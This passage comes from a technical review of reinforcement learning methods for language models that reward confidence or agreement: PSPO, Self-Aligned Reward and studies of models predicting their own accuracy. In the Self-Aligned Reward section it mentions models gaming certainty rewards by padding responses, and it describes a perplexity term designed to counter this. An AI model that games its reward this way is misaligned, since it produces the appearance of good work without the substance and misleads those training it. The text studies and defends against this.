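PSPO penalizes the popular error more and does not penalize the lone 9, whereas EMPO penalizes the 9 most heavily. PSPO can also train on groups in which every response is wrong, by making the most common mistake less likely. It treats all responses with no usable answer as giving the same answer, so it also penalizes frequent formatting failures. In the last fifth of training, PSPO gradually restores the agreement term to make single responses more accurate.

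So far, Fan has tested PSPO only in simulations with five possible answers per problem. In the most favourable one, the simulated model learns to concentrate ten times faster than it learns to tell problems apart. Pass@16 was 86.6% for GRPO and 95.8% for PSPO, and single-response accuracy at a temperature of 0.6 was 78.1% for GRPO and 78.8% for PSPO. MaxRL, an existing method that gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, did slightly better than PSPO on both measures, with 96.1% and 79.4%. GRPO with a plain entropy bonus also had higher single-response accuracy than PSPO, but its pass@16 was only 90.8%. When the model had no way to tell problems apart, the bonus made almost no difference and GRPO lost every minority answer. Fan acknowledges that the only way to find out which simulation large models resemble is to train them.

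### Confidence that depends on the question

A model can raise many certainty rewards by padding its responses. *Self-Aligned Reward*, from Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, compares the model's confidence in a response with and without the question in view. It uses perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token:

$$r = c + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{ppl}(y) - \mathrm{ppl}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{ppl}(y)}$$

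Here *c* is the verified reward, and the program limits the fraction to between −1 and 1. If the perplexity is 2.0 without the question and 1.5 with it, the fraction is 0.25. A repeated line is equally easy to predict with or without the question, so padding with repeated lines lowers the score.

Adding this term to GRPO shortened responses by 13% to 45% on four models but raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks by only 0.3 to 2.3 points. The paper's headline figure is 4%, but the larger accuracy gains came with PPO, where two models improved by 3.5 and 5.2 points and the other two got slightly worse.

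### What models learn about their own accuracy

If training with an answer key can make a model's confidence accurate on some questions, that confidence might serve as a reward on others. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models learn from such training by teaching ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and answered without writing out any reasoning.

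*Accuracy* here means the probability a model gives to the correct option. Yax and colleagues compared it with how concentrated the model's answers are, which they define for *M* options as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Concentration and accuracy can differ sharply. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the concentration is 0.88. The accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it isn't.

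Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on question categories held out of training. But on science and medicine, the models' predictions followed the concentration of their answers more closely than their accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. The model predicted high accuracy on many questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option.

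On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. However, the held-out questions were similar to the training data: they were easy multiplications, and the training set included harder multiplications and easy additions. When models trained on arithmetic faced science or medical questions, their predictions followed concentration again. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed concentration.

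On science and medicine, the models first learned to predict concentration, and this ability carried over to new topics. They later learned how accurate they were on individual training questions, but that knowledge didn't carry over. Reading the prediction from the middle of the network instead of the end mostly removed the ability to track accuracy but not the ability to predict concentration, so the models weren't simply copying their final answer probabilities.

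*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an earlier study from Anthropic, also found that trained self-prediction carried over only partly to new tasks and was poorly calibrated on them. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so the two may be internally indistinguishable. If so, on unfamiliar topics, a reward based on self-predictions would favour much the same confident mistakes as an agreement reward.

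That result may not extend to models that reason before answering, since working through a problem can reveal errors that the model would miss if it answered immediately. RLCR lets the model reason first, but its calibration error was still seven times as large on unfamiliar tasks as on HotpotQA.
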